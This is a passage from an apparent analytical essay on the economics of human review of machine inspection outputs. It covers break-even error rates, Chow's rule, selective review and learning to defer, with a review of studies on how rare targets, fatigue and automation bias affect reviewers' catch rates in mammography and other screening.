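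The formula treats d and a as fixed. *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy* (1982) distinguishes "predictable" inspectors, whose error rates are known and constant, from "erratic" ones, whose rates vary at random. For a single decision on whether to review, average rates are enough even for erratic reviewers, because G changes in proportion to changes in d and a. Averages mislead if reviewers do worst on the items where errors are most likely or most costly, or if their catch rate falls as errors become rare.

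### The 10,000 items in money

Take the invented machine with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, which inspects 10,000 items of which 60 are defective. Suppose a review costs $5, an escaped miss costs $20,000, and a false change costs $100. Reviewers catch 80% of the misses and wrongly change 1% of the correct clears. Then

e* = (5 + 0.01 × 100) / (0.8 × 20,000 + 0.01 × 100) = 6 / 16,001 = 0.0375%

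or about one wrong clear in 2,700. The table compares this machine with one that has 95% sensitivity and the same specificity.

| | 90% sensitivity | 95% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Clears | 9,449 | 9,446 |
| Misses among them | 6 | 3 |
| Error rate among clears | 0.0635% | 0.0318% |
| Losses that review prevents | $96,000 | $48,000 |
| Cost of the reviews | $47,245 | $47,230 |
| Cost of false changes | $9,443 | $9,443 |
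| Net gain from review | $39,312 | −$8,673 |
| Escaped misses with review | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Escaped misses without review | 6 | 3 |

Reviewing every item the machine clears gains about $39,000 with the first machine and loses about $9,000 with the second. Review breaks even at a sensitivity of 94.1%, when the machine misses about 3.5 of the 60 defects. So a difference of a few misses in 10,000 items determines whether thousands of reviews are worthwhile. That difference is hard to detect in practice, because a machine that averages six misses per 10,000 items will make three or fewer in about 15% of batches by chance.

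The last two rows show that a service can buy a better machine and still let more defects through. Suppose it reviews the clears of the first machine, then buys the second and stops reviewing. Its total cost, counting reviews, false changes and escaped misses, falls from about $81,000 to $60,000, but escaped misses rise from 1.2 to 3 per 10,000 items. That is a reasonable trade if $20,000 covers the harm from a miss, since the switch also avoids 94 false changes and frees the reviewers for other work. If $20,000 is too low, the service has made its results worse to save money.

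The same formula works for flags, but the two losses are swapped. An uncorrected false call might cost $100, while dismissing a correct flag, and with it a real defect, costs $20,000. With the same catch and false-change rates, the break-even error rate is 73%. About 90% of the machine's flags are wrong, so reviewing all 551 gains roughly $26,000. That gain disappears if reviewers dismiss more than 3.4% of the correct flags, or about two of the 54. The risk is real, since readers in the London trial of Warren and colleagues also overruled correct flags.

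### A rule based on the errors that remain

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, sets out a similar rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. Lonkar uses the probability r that an entry is still wrong after review. Accepting the machine's entry loses e·L on average, while reviewing it loses c + r·L. Review therefore pays when

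e > r + c/L

Lonkar's rule doesn't include the catch rate d or the false-change rate a, but r, the error rate after review, depends on both. An entry can be wrong after review because the reviewer missed an error or introduced one, so r = e·(1 − d) + (1 − e)·a. Substituting this into Lonkar's rule gives the formula for e* with F = L, so the two rules agree exactly when a false change costs as much as an escaped error.

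That is often reasonable for a bank statement, where a wrong amount does the same damage whoever entered it. It doesn't suit screening, where a needless recall does much less harm than a missed cancer. In the running example, treating every false change as a $20,000 error would raise the break-even from 0.0375% to 1.27%, and review would not seem worthwhile for either machine. To use Lonkar's rule when the costs differ, a service has to multiply the false changes in r by F/L.

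The remaining error, r, also falls as the machine improves, so it needs updating. With false changes scaled down, r is 0.0177% for the machine with 90% sensitivity, and Lonkar's threshold is 0.0427%. If the machine improves until 0.04% of its clears are wrong, a service that kept the old r would stop reviewing, because 0.04% is below that threshold. But updating r lowers the threshold to 0.038%, so review still pays.

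Lonkar's work is theoretical and contains no measurements of reviewers, but it gives a practical reason to prefer r in some settings. A service can estimate r by having experts recheck a sample of reviewed items, without working out why each error remained. But the service needs d and a to predict the effect of a better machine or a different reviewer.

### How the break-even responds to its inputs

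The next table changes one input of the running example at a time. The starting value of e* is 0.0375%.

| Input | Starting value | e* if halved | e* if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a review (c) | $5 | 0.022% | 0.069% |
| Loss from an escaped error (L) | $20,000 | 0.075% | 0.019% |
| Catch rate (d) | 80% | 0.075% | 0.030% (at 100%, the maximum) |
| False-change rate (a) | 1% | 0.034% | 0.044% |
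| Cost of a false change (F) | $100 | 0.034% | 0.044% |

If a backlog triples the cost of a review to $15, e* rises to 0.1%, and review no longer pays even for the machine with 90% sensitivity. At the original $5, review of that machine also stops paying if reviewers catch fewer than 47% of its misses.

False changes look unimportant in the table only because the example assumes a low rate of them. The mammography records of Bernstein and colleagues gave a catch rate of 63% and a false-change rate of 6.8%. Those rates would raise e* to 0.094%, again above the error rate of the machine with 90% sensitivity. If a needless recall costs $1,000 instead of $100, e* reaches 0.58%. A program that cleared every item would be wrong on 0.6%, so at those prices human reading would barely be worth paying for. This suggests that $20,000 is too low a cost for a missed cancer.

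Uncertainties in the inputs multiply. Suppose c, a and L could each be half or double the starting value, and d could be anywhere from 40% to 100%. Then e* could be as low as 0.0075% or as high as 0.30%, a fortyfold range that includes both machines' error rates. Some decisions are still clear. Deming's television circuits had a defect rate 1/67 of the break-even rate, so no plausible correction to the costs would have justified testing them all.

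Near the break-even error rate, it is uncertain whether review pays, but a wrong choice loses little money. Reviewing the items cleared by the machine with 95% sensitivity loses less than a dollar per item. Deming advises inspecting everything in such cases, because the costs are nearly equal and inspection supplies data. In his example, a car maker spends $20 to test an engine and an extra $960 to repair one that fails later, so the break-even failure rate is 2.08%. If 2% of engines fail, he recommends continuing the tests, even though they lose 80 cents per engine.

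### When a miss could be a catastrophe

The loss from an escaped error is usually the hardest input to estimate. Deming warns that repair is only a small part of the cost of a defect that reaches a customer. The business lost through unhappy customers and the people they talk to can be enormous, and he considers it impossible to estimate. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, accepts the logic of Deming's formula but has the same difficulty estimating damage to a company's reputation.

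Rare disasters make the problem worse, because L is an average over all misses. In the earlier turbine-blade example, more than half of the expected cost came from one miss in a thousand. It can help to calculate how large L would have to be for review to pay. For the machine with 95% sensitivity, that is about $23,600, only $3,600 more than the assumed $20,000.

Suppose a tiny share of misses leads to a catastrophe that costs $1 billion. This would add $3,600 to the average cost of a miss if it happened after about one miss in 277,000. Anyone who thinks it is more likely than that should keep reviewing. But the machine makes three misses per 10,000 items, so it would have to inspect more than 900 million items to make 277,000 misses. Hardly any inspection service will ever have records on that scale, so the decision depends on judging how a miss could turn into a disaster and what else might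 prevent it, such as a later inspection or a backup part.

As L grows without limit, e* falls to zero, and review pays however good the machine is. Anyone who refuses to put an upper limit on L would, by the same reasoning, have to add a second reviewer, a third and a fourth, since each might catch something. In practice, services stop somewhere, and where they stop implies a cost for a miss. If a second check of what the 95%-sensitivity machine clears worked as well as the first, it would pay only if a miss cost more than about $117,000. A service that pays for one check but not a second is acting as if a miss costs between $23,600 and $117,000.

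An organisation can also leave catastrophes out of the average and limit their frequency directly. Curious Cat's *Deming Management Concepts* notes that Deming accepted full inspection in extreme situations, such as those involving safety. Lonkar proposes maximum error rates for critical entries, such as payment amounts, that a system must meet however well it performs on everything else. Setting a maximum avoids putting a price on a disaster, but choosing one miss per 100,000 clears over one per million requires much the same judgement about how bad a miss could be.

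### When items are not alike

The main objection to all-or-none inspection is that real errors cluster, for example when a scanner drifts out of adjustment or a software update makes the machine worse at one kind of image. Clustering matters because an error found in one item is then evidence about the others, which a service can use to review some items and leave the rest. Clustering alone doesn't change the calculation, because average costs add up whether or not errors are independent.

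Deming proves that when a process is in statistical control, the number of bad parts in a random sample from a batch is unrelated to the number in the rest of the batch. Batches whose samples contain 17 bad parts are, on average, no worse in the remainder than batches whose samples contain none. Using such samples to decide which batches to inspect fully therefore works no better than tossing a coin, and costs more. For the subassemblies in his table, following a standard US military sampling plan would have cost twice the minimum.

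When quality swings unpredictably, a sample does carry information about the rest of its batch. Deming recommends Joyce Orsini's rules for that situation. If a defect let through costs at least 1,000 times as much as an inspection, the factory inspects every part. If it costs less than 10 times as much, the factory inspects none. In between, the factory checks 200 parts from each batch and inspects the rest only if it finds a bad one. In the running example, a miss costs 4,000 times as much as a review, so Orsini's rules would have a service that couldn't predict its machine's error rate review every clear, even if the long-run average were below the break-even.

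Papadakis points to the same weakness in Deming's rule. He says the rule critically assumes that control charts monitor the process continuously and that no batch made while the process was out of control reaches the inspector. Many machine-inspection services would struggle to show that they meet this assumption, because they learn about a miss only months or years later.

Reviewers can also discover why errors happen, a benefit the formula leaves out. Deming describes a factory, imagined by the statistician I. D. Hill, in which 20 machines make the same part. Nineteen make only good parts and one makes only bad ones. If every batch contains one part from each machine, 5% of each batch is defective. A manager who only compared 5% with the break-even would inspect every part, or none, indefinitely. An inspector who noticed that the bad parts all came from one machine could get it repaired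 and eliminate the defects.

If this kind of knowledge is worth v dollars per review, the numerator of the formula becomes c + a·F − v. A value of $1 would lower e* in the running example to 0.0312%, just low enough to justify reviewing the clears of the machine with 95% sensitivity. But v falls as reviews accumulate. The first few thousand may reveal most of what a service wants to know, leaving little to learn from the next hundred thousand. Learning is therefore a good reason to review a sample, but seldom to review everything. Deming tells factories that have stopped inspecting to keep looking at some incoming material, and SPC for Excel gives the same advice.

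The all-or-none rule applies only to items that nobody can tell apart. Suppose 10% of a service's clears come from an old scanner and 0.14% of those are wrong, while the error rate on the newer scanners is 0.02%. The overall rate is 0.032%, which is below the break-even. At the running example's prices, reviewing all of 10,000 clears would lose about $8,800, but reviewing only the 1,000 from the old scanner would gain about $16,400. Deming likewise recommends that a factory with two suppliers keep their parts and records separate and make a separate decision for each.

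## Choosing which outputs a person should see

*Selective review* means reviewing only the outputs that are most likely to be wrong or whose errors would have the worst consequences. Reviewers can sort the items the machine cleared by score, since an item that scores just below the threshold is more likely to be defective than one that scores near zero. Items cleared from the old scanner's images are also easy to separate, because every image has a record of its source.

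Suppose the machine with 90% sensitivity gives low scores to 7,000 of its 9,449 clears, and that these contain one miss while the other 2,449 contain five. The prices and the reviewers stay the same, so e* is still 0.0375%.

| | Low-score clears | Other clears | All clears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clears | 7,000 | 2,449 | 9,449 |
| Misses | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Error rate | 0.014% | 0.204% | 0.0635% |
| Losses that review prevents | $16,000 | $80,000 | $96,000 |
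| Cost of the reviews | $35,000 | $12,245 | $47,245 |
| Cost of false changes | $6,999 | $2,444 | $9,443 |
| Net gain from review | −$25,999 | $65,311 | $39,312 |

Reviewing only the higher-scoring clears gains about $65,000, compared with about $39,000 for reviewing all of them, and takes about a quarter as many readings. But an average of 2 misses go uncaught instead of 1.2. Reviewing the lower-scoring clears too would cost about $42,000 and catch 0.8 more misses on average, which is worthwhile only if a miss costs more than about $52,500.

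As with the old scanner, selective review can pay where full review doesn't. If the 95%-sensitivity machine's three misses split between the groups in the same proportions, reviewing only the higher-scoring items it cleared gains about $25,000.

Real scores can separate cases this well. The counts that Bernstein and colleagues published for the Mirai model show how the error rate rises with the score among the 107,506 mammograms at or below 0.50:

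| Mirai score | Exams | Cancers | Error rate if cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.05 | 41,127 | 49 | 0.12% |
| 0.05 to 0.20 | 44,093 | 174 | 0.39% |
| 0.20 to 0.50 | 22,286 | 252 | 1.13% |
| All three bands | 107,506 | 475 | 0.44% |

e* came to 0.58%, given those radiologists' catch and false-change rates and a cost of $1,000 per needless recall. A service that compared this with the 0.44% average would review none of these exams. If reviewers did equally well in every band, reviewing every exam would lose about $1.8 million, but reviewing only the top band would gain about $1.6 million.

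The savings from a narrower review are easier to see than the harm. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* models the costs of breast screening. The plan that saved the most on screening, €29,376, left exams with risk scores of 0 to 7 to the software and gave the rest one human reader. Under that plan, the health gained fell from 10.8 to 5.2 quality-adjusted life years.

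A service should also choose its groups before it looks at where the misses fell. Anyone who tries enough cut-offs on the same six misses will find one that seems to separate them. Even with a cut-off fixed in advance, one miss in 7,000 clears is weak evidence that a group's miss rate is below e*. A group that averaged three misses per 7,000, which is above e*, would have one or none about a fifth of the time.

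### Chow's rule

A service that has a separate estimate for every item doesn't need groups. C. K. Chow worked out the rule for this case in papers that *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (2025) dates to 1957 and 1970. The earlier paper was about machines that recognise characters. If an output has a chance q of being wrong, acting on it loses q·L on average, while passing it to a person costs c. *Chow's rule* is to pass the output on when q is at least c/L.

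In the running example, c/L is $5/$20,000, or 0.025%. This is Deming's break-even rate applied to a single item, and it also assumes that the reviewer is always right. Because the example's reviewers make mistakes, the threshold rises to e*, which is 0.0375%.

The costs can differ from item to item, as in the version of the rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). If a miss in one critical part would cost $100,000 instead of $20,000, the break-even for that part falls to 0.0075%. A clear with a 0.02% chance of being wrong is then worth reviewing for that part, but not for parts where a miss would cost $20,000. A long queue raises the break-even because it raises c for every item.

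Chow's rule doesn't need an exact probability, only an estimate that falls on the correct side of a threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a review that costs a fifth as much as an error. The machine should then decide alone whenever its estimated probability of being correct is above 80%, so estimates of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision.

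### Two thresholds

Inspection software can either clear an item or flag it on its own. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) therefore uses two thresholds. The machine decides "no" when its score is below the lower threshold and "yes" when it is above the upper one, and a person decides everything in between. Given a limit on the number of reviews, the method finds the pair of thresholds that gives the best results.

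They assume that reviewers never make mistakes, a simplification they chose so that they could study the thresholds on their own. The running example shows how much this matters. Let p be the chance that an item is defective:

| | Clear without review | Send to a person | Flag without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewer | p below 0.025% | 0.025% to 95% | p above 95% |
| Reviewer with d = 80%, a = 1% | p below 0.0375% | 0.0375% to 27% | p above 27% |

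The upper threshold falls so far because reviewers sometimes dismiss real defects. For an item with a 50% chance of being defective, review saves an average of $40 in needless recalls, but it loses $100 through dismissed defects and costs $5 in time.

Muric and Minton show that if both kinds of error cost the same, the items most worth reviewing are those with a defect probability near 50%. That rule would be badly wrong for most inspection work, where the costs differ. In the running example, a miss costs 200 times as much as a false call, so review is worth most, about $74 an item, when the chance of a defect is 0.5%.

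In their simulations, each additional review gained less than the one before. They also applied the method to their company's software, which decides whether two records refer to the same thing. Reviewing fewer than 3% of pairs gave an F1 score, which combines sensitivity and precision, above 0.985 out of 1. They had no correct answers to compare with, so they calculated that score by assuming the software's probabilities were right. The test therefore shows that the method runs on real scores, but it doesn't show that the decisions were accurate.

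### Errors the machine is confident about

A machine is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy. If it gives each of 10,000 clears a 0.02% chance of being wrong, about two should be wrong. A calibrated machine can still be useless for selective review. If it gave all 9,449 clears in the example the same 0.0635% chance of being wrong, it would be perfectly calibrated, but nobody could tell from its scores which clears to check.

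*The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) describes work finding that Chow's rule does poorly when the probabilities contain large errors. Clears are especially difficult because their break-even chance of error is a few hundredths of a percent. A service needs a great many clears with known outcomes to tell a 0.02% chance of error from a 0.2% chance, and that difference determines whether a person should look.

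Some newer models fall far short of that standard. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) examines the stated confidence of vision-language models, which answer questions about images, when they read brain scans. It cites audits in which such models' average confidence in their wrong answers was 82% to 97%. It also describes a comparison of nine ways of estimating confidence on medical images. The nine differed most where confidence was high, where a clinician would act on it.

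Even a well-calibrated score can become inaccurate when prevalence changes, because the error rate among clears changes too. If prevalence doubled, the 7,000 low-score clears in the example would contain about two misses, still below the break-even point. If it tripled, they would contain about three, and the service should start reviewing them.

The most dangerous failure is a confident error on an unfamiliar kind of case. Suppose a new type of crack appears in 5 of the 10,000 items, and the machine gives these items the same low scores as sound ones. The low-score group now contains six misses, and reviewing it would gain about $54,000. But no one sees these items under selective review. The reviewers continue to find about four misses among the other clears, so their records don't reveal the problem. Retraining the machine on those records wouldn't help, because they contain no examples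 of the new crack.

Running a second machine and reviewing only the disagreements has the same weakness. *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) compared two procedures for answering questions about 48 reports on Singapore's electricity demand. The procedures disagreed on five reports. Checking those five proved that the procedures were equally accurate, but not how often they were right. Checking all 48 showed that each was right on only eight.

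A service can find errors the machine made with high confidence only by reviewing some items that its selection rule would skip. The most general way to do this is to review a random sample. The service can also send an item to a person regardless of the machine's score, for reasons such as a new scanner, an unfamiliar alloy or a poor image.

### Comparing the person with the machine

A confidence score estimates how likely the machine is to be wrong, but not whether a person would do any better. Suppose one group of clears has an error rate of 0.2%, but the misses are cracks so faint that reviewers catch only 10% of them. At the example's prices, a review prevents an average loss of $4 and costs about $6. Another group has an error rate of only 0.1%, but reviewers catch 80% of its misses, so a review prevents an average loss of $16. A rule based on the machine's confidence would send people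 the first group instead of the second, even though reviewing the first costs more than it saves.

Learning to defer uses a model that estimates, from past cases, whether the machine or a person is more likely to be right about a new one. In the break-even formula, d and a can vary between cases, as well as e. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) attributes early versions to Madras and colleagues in 2018 and to Mozannar and Sontag in 2020. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) describes one approach, in which the model learns to give low scores to cases that the expert got right and the machine got wrong. The service then sends the lowest-scoring new cases to the expert.

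This needs more data than a confidence threshold does. Somebody has to collect human readings and correct answers for the same cases, including cases the machine would normally handle alone.

Choosing which outputs a person sees can help a lot, because people and algorithms that perform similarly on average can be better at different cases. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) compared radiologists with several algorithms at detecting atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. Overall, their performance didn't differ significantly. But in a group containing 29.6% of the cases, the radiologists did better than every algorithm, even though they saw only the X-ray and not the patient's history.

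A person's accuracy when working alone is also a poor guide to their value as a reviewer. Bui and Mai show this with language models as the reviewers. Two models each answered 803 of 1,000 questions correctly on their own, then reviewed a third model's answers, of which 786 were correct. One repaired 98 errors but spoiled 122 correct answers, leaving 762 correct. The other repaired 93 errors and spoiled 66 correct answers, leaving 813 correct. A service choosing between human reviewers needs to know how many errors each one repairs and how many correct answers each one spoils.

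Those counts may also differ between clears and flags. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examined how radiologists used software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists accepted its clears more readily than its flags, but when they overruled a clear, follow-up imaging was more likely to support them than when they rejected a flag. If that holds elsewhere, a reviewer's objection to a clear deserves more weight than the dismissal of a flag.

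### Routing rules tested on real decisions

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without a program's predictions. The program was more accurate than 78% of them, judged against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists. Yet seeing its predictions didn't improve the radiologists' average accuracy, because the predictions raised accuracy when the program was very confident but lowered it when the program was uncertain.

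The economists found that this happened because radiologists gave the program's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings, even though both came partly from the same image. The patient's history, which the program didn't have, made the radiologists more accurate. After weighing accuracy against the cost of radiologists' time, the economists concluded that most cases should go either to the program alone or to a radiologist who can't see its prediction.

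*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that hiding uncertain predictions limited the harm from people relying too much on the machine but increased missed diagnoses.

*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used public data from the same line of research, covering 324 chest X-rays, and reached a different conclusion about showing people the machine's output. The program alone was right on 92.0% of judgements, radiologists alone on 91.9%, and radiologists with the program's help on 92.3%. Ordinary learning to defer, which chose between the program and an unaided radiologist, did no better. Adding a third choice, a radiologist who could see the program's output, raised accuracy to 97.5%, with people making 38% of the judgements.

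The study pooled the readings of several radiologists, which removes some of the individual mistakes that mattered in the economists' experiment. The study is also small, and its two larger tests used simulated results for the assisted radiologists.

Its most useful finding may be that a rule based only on the disease in question worked as well as one that also used the program's output. Adding image data generally made the best type of model worse. A rule based only on the disease is a short list of which diseases a person should judge and which the program should. The list would be easy to check and explain, but it would save less time than the 38% suggests, because a person would still have to open every X-ray to judge the diseases assigned to people.

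The most direct comparison of routing rules comes from a fact-checking study, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) asked members of the public to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, with GPT-4o as the machine. They measured people's accuracy at each level of machine confidence, calculated which arrangements should work best, and tested five of them on new participants.

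| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People without the machine | 68.9% |
| People who see the machine's probability | 72.3% |
| People who see one of three broad signals | 72.5% |
| The machine alone (not one of the five) | 73.3% |
| The machine when confident, otherwise people without its help | 74.7% |
| The machine when confident, otherwise people who see its probability | 74.9% |

People did better than the machine only when the machine put the chance that a statement was true between 33% and 69%; outside that range, they would have done better to follow it. This supports the two-threshold approach for real reviewers, who make mistakes. These thresholds don't apply to inspection, because the experiment counted both kinds of error equally and about two-thirds of the statements were true.

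The researchers then estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much better model released in 2026. The share of statements sent to people fell from 45.5% to 13.9%, and the gain in accuracy over using the machine alone fell from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. Each additional correct answer would take about 35 human judgements instead of 20. Even that gain is uncertain, because the researchers checked 20 of the new model's apparent errors and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous reference answers. A selection rule can therefore keep sending people a substantial share of cases when their help adds little, so a service should track the gain as well as the share.

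### When a flag replaces the rest of the review

A service can also choose which *parts* of an item a person should examine. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, divided the assessment of about 3,400 scientific papers into ten aspects, such as novelty and clarity. A language model assessed all ten, and human assessments replaced or supplemented the model's on a few. This approach predicted the final review score about as well as full human review did, with only 20–30% of the human input. Human input helped most on aspects that strongly affected the final score and were still uncertain after the model's assessment.

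Machine flags similarly point reviewers to one part of an item, which saves time but can leave the rest unexamined. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated this effect for SNAP, the US food-benefit programme. From October 2027, states must pay part of the cost of benefits if errors make up 6% or more of the money they pay out. Many states are therefore considering a second check of each case before they pay.

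The simulation used records of real payment errors, but its figures for machine and reviewer performance were assumptions. In an ordinary review, a person spends ten minutes on one part of a case, such as earned income, and has a 50% chance of correcting all the errors there. A person checking a machine flag spends five minutes and has an 80% chance of correcting the error if it is real. The machine flags 80% of the errors it could detect from the documents. It never flags an error that leaves no trace in them, such as income from a job the applicant didn't mention.

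In the main combined plan, reviewers check all the flags first and then carry out ordinary reviews of the unflagged cases, starting with the riskiest. If the machine flags a family's rent, nobody looks for an undeclared job. This happens even when the flag is false, so a false flag on one part of a case can cause a real error in another part to go unnoticed.

The combined plan still works well overall. Of the 27 states and other jurisdictions that start at or above the 6% limit, it brings 26 below it, compared with 25 for ordinary reviews guided by risk scores and 19 for flags alone. Where both reach the limit, ordinary review typically costs about seven times as much as the combined plan, excluding the cost of building the software.

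The exception is Washington, D.C., which needs to eliminate about 57% of its error dollars but eliminates only 55%. Chohlas-Wood also tested a plan in which reviewers check the flags in a case and review its unflagged parts as usual. This plan brings all 27 jurisdictions below the limit, including D.C., though it usually costs more in the other jurisdictions.

Further tests show why it is risky to let a flag end the search. If the machine detects only 60% of the errors it could detect, instead of 80%, the main combined plan still succeeds in 25 jurisdictions. If reviewers correct only 60% of the real errors it flags, the number falls to 24. An error the machine fails to flag may still come up in an ordinary review if nothing else in the case is flagged, but an error that a reviewer wrongly dismisses is not reviewed again.

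The same can happen when an analyst checks a flagged dent in a reactor tube, or a radiologist checks the one spot that software has outlined on a mammogram. Once they have dealt with the flag, the rest of the tube or mammogram is in effect cleared by the software but unreviewed. The rest has its own error rate, and searching it is worthwhile if that rate is high enough to justify the extra minutes.

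## How well reviewers catch errors that have become rare

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that reviewers catch 80% of the machine's misses, however few there are. But in the running example, a person who checks every clear sees a wrong one only about once in 1,575 readings, and even less often with a better machine.

Psychologists have studied three effects that could lower the catch rate in such work. The *prevalence effect* is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The *vigilance decrement* is a fall in performance over a long session, and it can happen even when targets are common. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily, and it can affect the first item of the day as much as the last. These effects need different remedies. For example, a break may restore attention, but it won't address the prevalence effect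 because errors will be just as rare afterwards.

### Rare targets

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search for targets in simulated baggage. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the bags contained one, 16% when one bag in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. False alarms were negligible.

The usual explanation is that when targets are rare, people demand more evidence before they call something a target and give up searching sooner. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found a large shift towards answering "absent" at low prevalence, about 1.8 standard deviations, but no reliable change in people's ability to tell targets from other things. Professionals shifted about as much as novices.

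The laboratory figures may overstate the effect on real inspectors. The shift was larger when experimenters told participants after every trial whether they were right, which seldom happens in a hospital. In recent experiments on road hazards and cancerous blood cells, the shift appeared only with such feedback. Small studies also tended to report the largest shifts, which can be a sign that weaker results went unpublished.

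Most of the experiments, however, used a prevalence of 2% to 5%, whereas only 0.06% of the clears in the running example are wrong. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes one of the few tests near that level, a baggage-screening game. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They were looking for 78 different items at once, so the result may apply more to rare *kinds* of target than to targets that are rare overall. It still suggests that reviewers are more likely to miss a new type of crack.

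The best evidence from real work comes from a Boston hospital. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Cancer remained rare, rising from about 0.3% to 1% of cases, and no radiologist reported recognising a planted case. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases, half of them with cancer, in one session of about three hours and missed an average of 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in normal work were found by all six.

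The later reading differed from the earlier one not only in prevalence but also in setting, since it took place in a laboratory and affected no patients. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made the radiologists less careful in the later session. They also note that a test with half the cases positive is impossible in a real clinic, because radiologists would notice the high rate at once.

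A Swedish study, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), found a similar gap. It used 758 old screening mammograms, half of them from women who received a cancer diagnosis within two years. The original radiologists had recalled 61% of the women with cancer and 2% of those without. Three study radiologists who read this set recalled 81% and 33%, respectively. They were different people and had no earlier images to compare, so prevalence can't explain the whole difference. But they recalled more women in both groups, which fits a lower threshold for recall.

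Some tests with medical images found that rarity had little or no effect. Evans and colleagues discuss laboratory work by Gur and colleagues in which prevalence did not change how well readers separated normal from abnormal images. A reanalysis suggested, however, that the readers' threshold for calling an image abnormal had moved. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy.

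A trial in which half of the machine's outputs are wrong is a quick and cheap way for a service to estimate its catch rate, but it probably overstates the rate in live work, where errors are rarer. If the example's 80% came from such a trial and fell in the same proportion as in Boston, the live catch rate would be about 64%.

### Long sessions

Radar operators in the Second World War became worse at detecting aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes, which was the first evidence of a vigilance decrement. Mackworth then had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance also dropped after half an hour.

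A jump of the hand lasts only a moment. But *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a screening image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. A reader whose attention wanders can look again.

In real breast screening, detection declines little or not at all as a session goes on. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed the mammograms of 1,069,566 English women, read by 360 specialists who set their own pace. The share of cancers the specialists found did not change over 200 cases read without a break of 20 minutes or more, but the share of women they recalled fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, and their average time per case fell from 74 to 55 seconds.

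Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, examined 2.9 million Norwegian readings and estimated that a radiologist's sensitivity fell slightly, from 88.6% at the tenth case in a batch to 85.9% at the 150th. They counted a cancer as missed only if the other reader had caught it, whereas the English study also included cancers that appeared within three years of screening. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that readers in both countries became more reluctant to recall women as a session went on. In England this mostly spared healthy women a recall, but in Norway it may also have led readers to miss some cancers.

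Even the Norwegian decline would matter little in the running example. If the catch rate fell in the same proportion, e* would rise from 0.0375% to 0.0387%.

### Trusting the machine's answer

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two mistakes that automation bias produces. A person can follow wrong advice, which is an error of commission, or miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, which is an error of omission. Errors of omission are the danger when people review items the machine has cleared.

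*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion. The researchers gave them suggestions from a simulated AI product, which the radiologists believed was real. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
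|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures can't be applied directly to a clinic, because the experiment measured choices between categories, not whether a woman with cancer was sent home, and 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. People would probably trust a machine more if it were wrong only once in a thousand times, but the experiment didn't test this.

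Experience also helped in a small 2025 study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without software. On scans where the software wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers chose a rating of unremarkable 63% of the time without its marks but only 23% of the time with them. Very experienced readers did so 63% of the time either way. These errors were false alarms, so the study doesn't show how experienced readers respond when the software wrongly clears a scan.

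Six weeks after their first session, the Swedish radiologists read the same 758 mammograms again, this time with output from commercial software, so they could see which ones it had cleared. They found 16 cancers they had missed before, but missed 39 they had found before. Their sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%, closer to the software's 69%, while the share of healthy women they recalled fell from 33% to 14%. A hospital might welcome that trade, but someone relying on these readers to catch cancers the software missed would not.

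People sometimes trust the machine too little, as radiologists did in the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues. But those radiologists also treated the program's predictions as independent of their own readings. When both the program and the radiologist have missed a faint tumour, a radiologist who forgets that both readings come from the same image will find the program's clear result more reassuring than it should be.

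### Hard cases for both

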